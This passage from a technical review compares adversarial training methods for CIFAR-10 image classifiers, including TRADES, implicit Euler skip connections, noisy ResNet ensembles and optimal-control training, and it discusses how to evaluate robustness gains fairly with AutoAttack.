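The 2019 network and the leading one both use TRADES, but their scores differ by 20 points because of size, data and training details. Huang and colleagues compared SONet with a ten-layer TRADES network whose lowest score was 39.77%. That network was a reasonable match for SONet's size, but far from the best that adversarial training could do, even at the time.

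*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the WideResNet-94-16 first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this leaderboard category, all published between 2018 and 2024, so the unchanged record may partly reflect a lack of new entries.

One other entry, MeanSparse, seemed to beat the record with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. It takes the already trained WideResNet-94-16 and adds an operation that removes small variations in the network's features. An attack that used a smooth approximation to get a gradient through this operation lowered the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

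Further gains from scale seem to require far more compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

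Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 adversarial images that fooled the leading network. From the answers, they judged that 727 of the images were no longer recognisable as the labelled object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

### What adversarial training does differently

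A stability constraint limits how far apart two states can move, regardless of their labels, while adversarial training uses the labels and the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed to move the decision boundary away from the data. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes this as maximising the margin, the distance between the data and the boundary.

Suppose each image has only two features. The first is 1 for 90% of cats and −1 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of dogs and 1 for the rest. The second is 0.02 for every cat and −0.02 for every dog. A classifier that uses the second feature as its score labels every clean image correctly. It is also non-expansive, because the score never changes by more than the input does. But an attacker with ε = 0.03 can flip the sign of that feature in every image, so robust accuracy is 0%.

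Adversarial training would train the network on images in which the second feature has the wrong sign. The network would then have to rely on the first feature, which gives 90% accuracy with or without the attack. Natural accuracy would fall by 10 points because the network would give up the second feature, which is useful on clean images but weak enough for the attack to flip its sign.

A stability constraint doesn't indicate which feature the network should use, but the margin losses for certified networks do, because they also use the labels and a chosen perturbation budget.

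### The costs of adversarial training

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Training with a single-step attack takes much less computation, but it can fail completely, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet-28-10 trained with FGSM at 8/255 had 84.89% natural accuracy but 0% under AutoAttack.

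Newer single-step methods try to prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports four ResNet-18 training runs without a collapse and an average accuracy of 50.45% under AutoAttack. Under another strong attack, the method scored 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for multi-step training. If such results hold for larger networks, saving computation becomes a weaker argument for stable architectures.

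Adversarial training can greatly reduce the natural accuracy of small networks. *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) reports that it lowered a ResNet-20's natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.10% to 75.11%, and a ResNet-110's from 94.30% to 82.19%. The leading network on RobustBench is about one point less accurate than the naturally trained network in the table, but it is much larger and was trained on far more data.

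Robustness also transfers only partly between norms. The TRADES network that Kang and colleagues combined with SODEF had 59.42% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports 69.24% for a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks, although the two networks also differ in architecture. Stability guarantees have the same limitation because they also depend on the norm.

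### Implicit Euler skip connections

Li, He and Lin (2020), in *Implicit Euler Skip Connections*, used a more stable solver to improve adversarially trained ResNets. The explicit Euler step of a residual block, x + f(x), uses the rate of change at the start of the step. The implicit Euler method uses the rate at the end, so the new state y has to satisfy

y = x + f(y)

If f(x) = −2.1x, the explicit step multiplies every gap by −1.1, so gaps grow even though the exact solutions get closer together. The implicit step divides every gap by 3.1. It also shrinks the gap between rotating states, which the explicit step always enlarges. But it can't make an expanding equation stable. For f(x) = 0.5x, the implicit step doubles every gap, while the exact solution enlarges each gap by only 65%.

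Solving for y exactly would take too long, so each block starts with the ordinary output x + f(x) and improves it with K steps of gradient descent on the squared error ‖y − x − f(y)‖². Most of the experiments use K = 1, which roughly doubles the training computation.

The theorem in the paper assumes an exact solution, and one correction may not get close to it. By hand calculation, for f(x) = −2.1x and a gradient step size of 0.05, one correction changes the factor multiplying x from −1.1 to 0.27, near the exact 0.32. For f(x) = −3x and a step size of 0.1, it changes the factor from −2 to 5.2, so the gap between two inputs grows more than it would without the correction.

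With natural training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM rose only slightly, from 67.89% to 68.69%, at a budget of only 1/255. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their naturally trained network can't stay stable under strong attacks, so they combined the design with adversarial training. The table compares the same networks with and without implicit connections on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Natural, without / with (%) | PGD-20, without / with (%) |
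|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 80.12 / 80.14 | 39.89 / 40.91 |
| ResNet-34 | PGD | 82.41 / 82.50 | 42.67 / 43.89 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 83.83 / 84.49 | 44.07 / 45.31 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 84.95 / 85.62 | 55.50 / 58.06 |

The WideResNet's accuracy also rose from 53.95% to 57.01% under PGD-100 and from 61.62% to 66.25% under CW. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In a separate test with a ResNet-34, applying layers repeatedly with shared weights raised accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.1 points, while the implicit connections raised it by 1.2 points.

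Li and colleagues didn't report AutoAttack results, and RobustBench has no entry for their network. The original TRADES network scored 56.61% under PGD-20 and 53.08% under AutoAttack. This 3.5-point drop is larger than the 2.6-point gain from the implicit connections, so the gain might not hold under a stronger attack.

Other papers use related solvers. *Robust Neural Networks Inspired by Strong Stability Preserving Runge-Kutta Methods* (Kim et al., 2020) also reports that its design complements adversarial training. *IM-BERT* (2025) applies implicit Euler steps to a language model.

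### Ensembles of noisy ResNets

Wang and colleagues add random noise to the motion and average the resulting scores. If g is the final layer and F is the learned rate of change, the score for an input x₀ becomes

u(x₀) = E[g(x(1))], where dx = F(x, t)dt + σdB and x(0) = x₀

Here E is the average over random paths, B is Brownian motion (continuous random noise), and σ sets the amount of noise. By the Feynman–Kac formula, this average solves a convection–diffusion equation, the type that describes how heat spreads in a moving fluid, and the equation's diffusion term smooths the scores.

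Smoothing can remove small, irregular regions that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a strip 0.01 wide labeled "dog" lies inside a large "cat" region. If F = 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, at most 4% of the paths end in the strip, so the averaged classifier labels the strip "cat". But if the boundary is a straight line with equal and opposite scores on either side, the noise makes the score change more gradually without moving the boundary.

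Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise after every residual block and averaged a few jointly trained networks. They used adversarial training with ten-step PGD and attacked the resulting models with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They averaged each gradient over five runs so that the noise would not hide it.

| Adversarially trained model | Natural (%) | Under 20-step attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-20 | 75.11 | 46.03 |
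| Two ResNet-20s, no noise | 75.75 | 47.28 |
| One ResNet-20 with noise | 77.21 | 49.06 |
| Two ResNet-20s with noise | 80.34 | 50.06 |
| Five ResNet-20s with noise | 82.52 | 51.48 |

Adding noise to a single network raised its accuracy under attack by 3 points. Averaging five noisy networks added another 2.4 points but took about five times as much computation as using one. However, two noisy ResNet-20s did slightly better than one ResNet-44 (78.89% natural and 48.85% under attack), which has more parameters than the pair.

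The noise doesn't replace adversarial training. When Wang and colleagues trained the noisy networks naturally, the same attack left at most 0.03% accuracy.

AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of the five-network ensemble to 45.56%, about 6 points below the reported figure. The ensemble is still substantially robust, but less so than the original attack indicated. The plain ResNet-20 would probably lose accuracy under AutoAttack too, so its AutoAttack score is needed to tell how much of the 5.5-point gain remains.

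### Robust training as optimal control

In optimal control, a planner chooses controls that steer a system towards a goal. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) treats a network's layers as time steps and its weights as the controls, while an attacker tries to raise the final loss by perturbing the starting state. This is the same min-max problem as adversarial training, but the time structure suggests a way to solve it with less computation.

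The adversarial perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the gradient at the first layer's output multiplied by the derivative of the first layer. An algorithm can therefore compute the gradient at the first layer's output once, hold it fixed, and update the perturbation several times using only the first layer. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* proves that a training algorithm of this kind converges.

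You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), a method based on this control approach, has 87.20% natural accuracy and 44.83% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench. Standard PGD training of the same architecture has 87.14% and 44.04%. YOPO matched the robustness of standard training in this comparison. Its main benefit is that it needs less computation, and it doesn't make the network's dynamics more stable.

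For neural ODEs, the evidence comes from much smaller problems. *A minimax optimal control approach for robust neural ODEs* (2023) trains on weighted adversarial perturbations of each data point instead of only the worst one. In low-dimensional tests, this gave better accuracy than uniform weights and more stable training than the worst-case method. *Control Disturbance Rejection in Neural ODEs* (2025) trains networks to withstand disturbances to the controls and tests them on a two-class problem. Because these disturbances change the controls rather than an input image, its results don't measure adversarial robustness in the usual sense.

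### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would train the same network with and without the stable component, using the same data and training budget. It would also match model size and computation, because a solver may evaluate its layers many times. Implicit connections and noise add between 1 and 6 points, while larger networks and more data helped raise the TRADES score by 20 points. Comparing a new design with an old published score can therefore hide the design's effect entirely.

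The evaluation has to be equally strong for both networks. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) points out that PGD can overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained networks because they saw PGD attacks during training, so it tests them with AutoAttack. For networks with an ODE block, AutoAttack may not be enough either. The evaluator should also try:

- gradients through the exact steps that the solver took, and through a fixed-step replacement
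- losses based on the raw scores
- a gradient-free attack
- images made by attacking the same network without the ODE block.

Small changes in the evaluation protocol matter when the claimed gain is a point or two. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, uses a quarter of the test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. Repeated training runs would show whether a gain exceeds the normal variation between runs.

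SODEF's RobustBench entry comes closest to testing whether a stable architecture improves on adversarial training, since it adds an ODE block to an existing adversarially trained network and includes a transfer attack that avoids the solver. Under that attack, the ODE block slightly lowered robust accuracy. Zubov-Net showed a small gain with TRADES, but this gain has not been tested with an attack tailored to its classifier.
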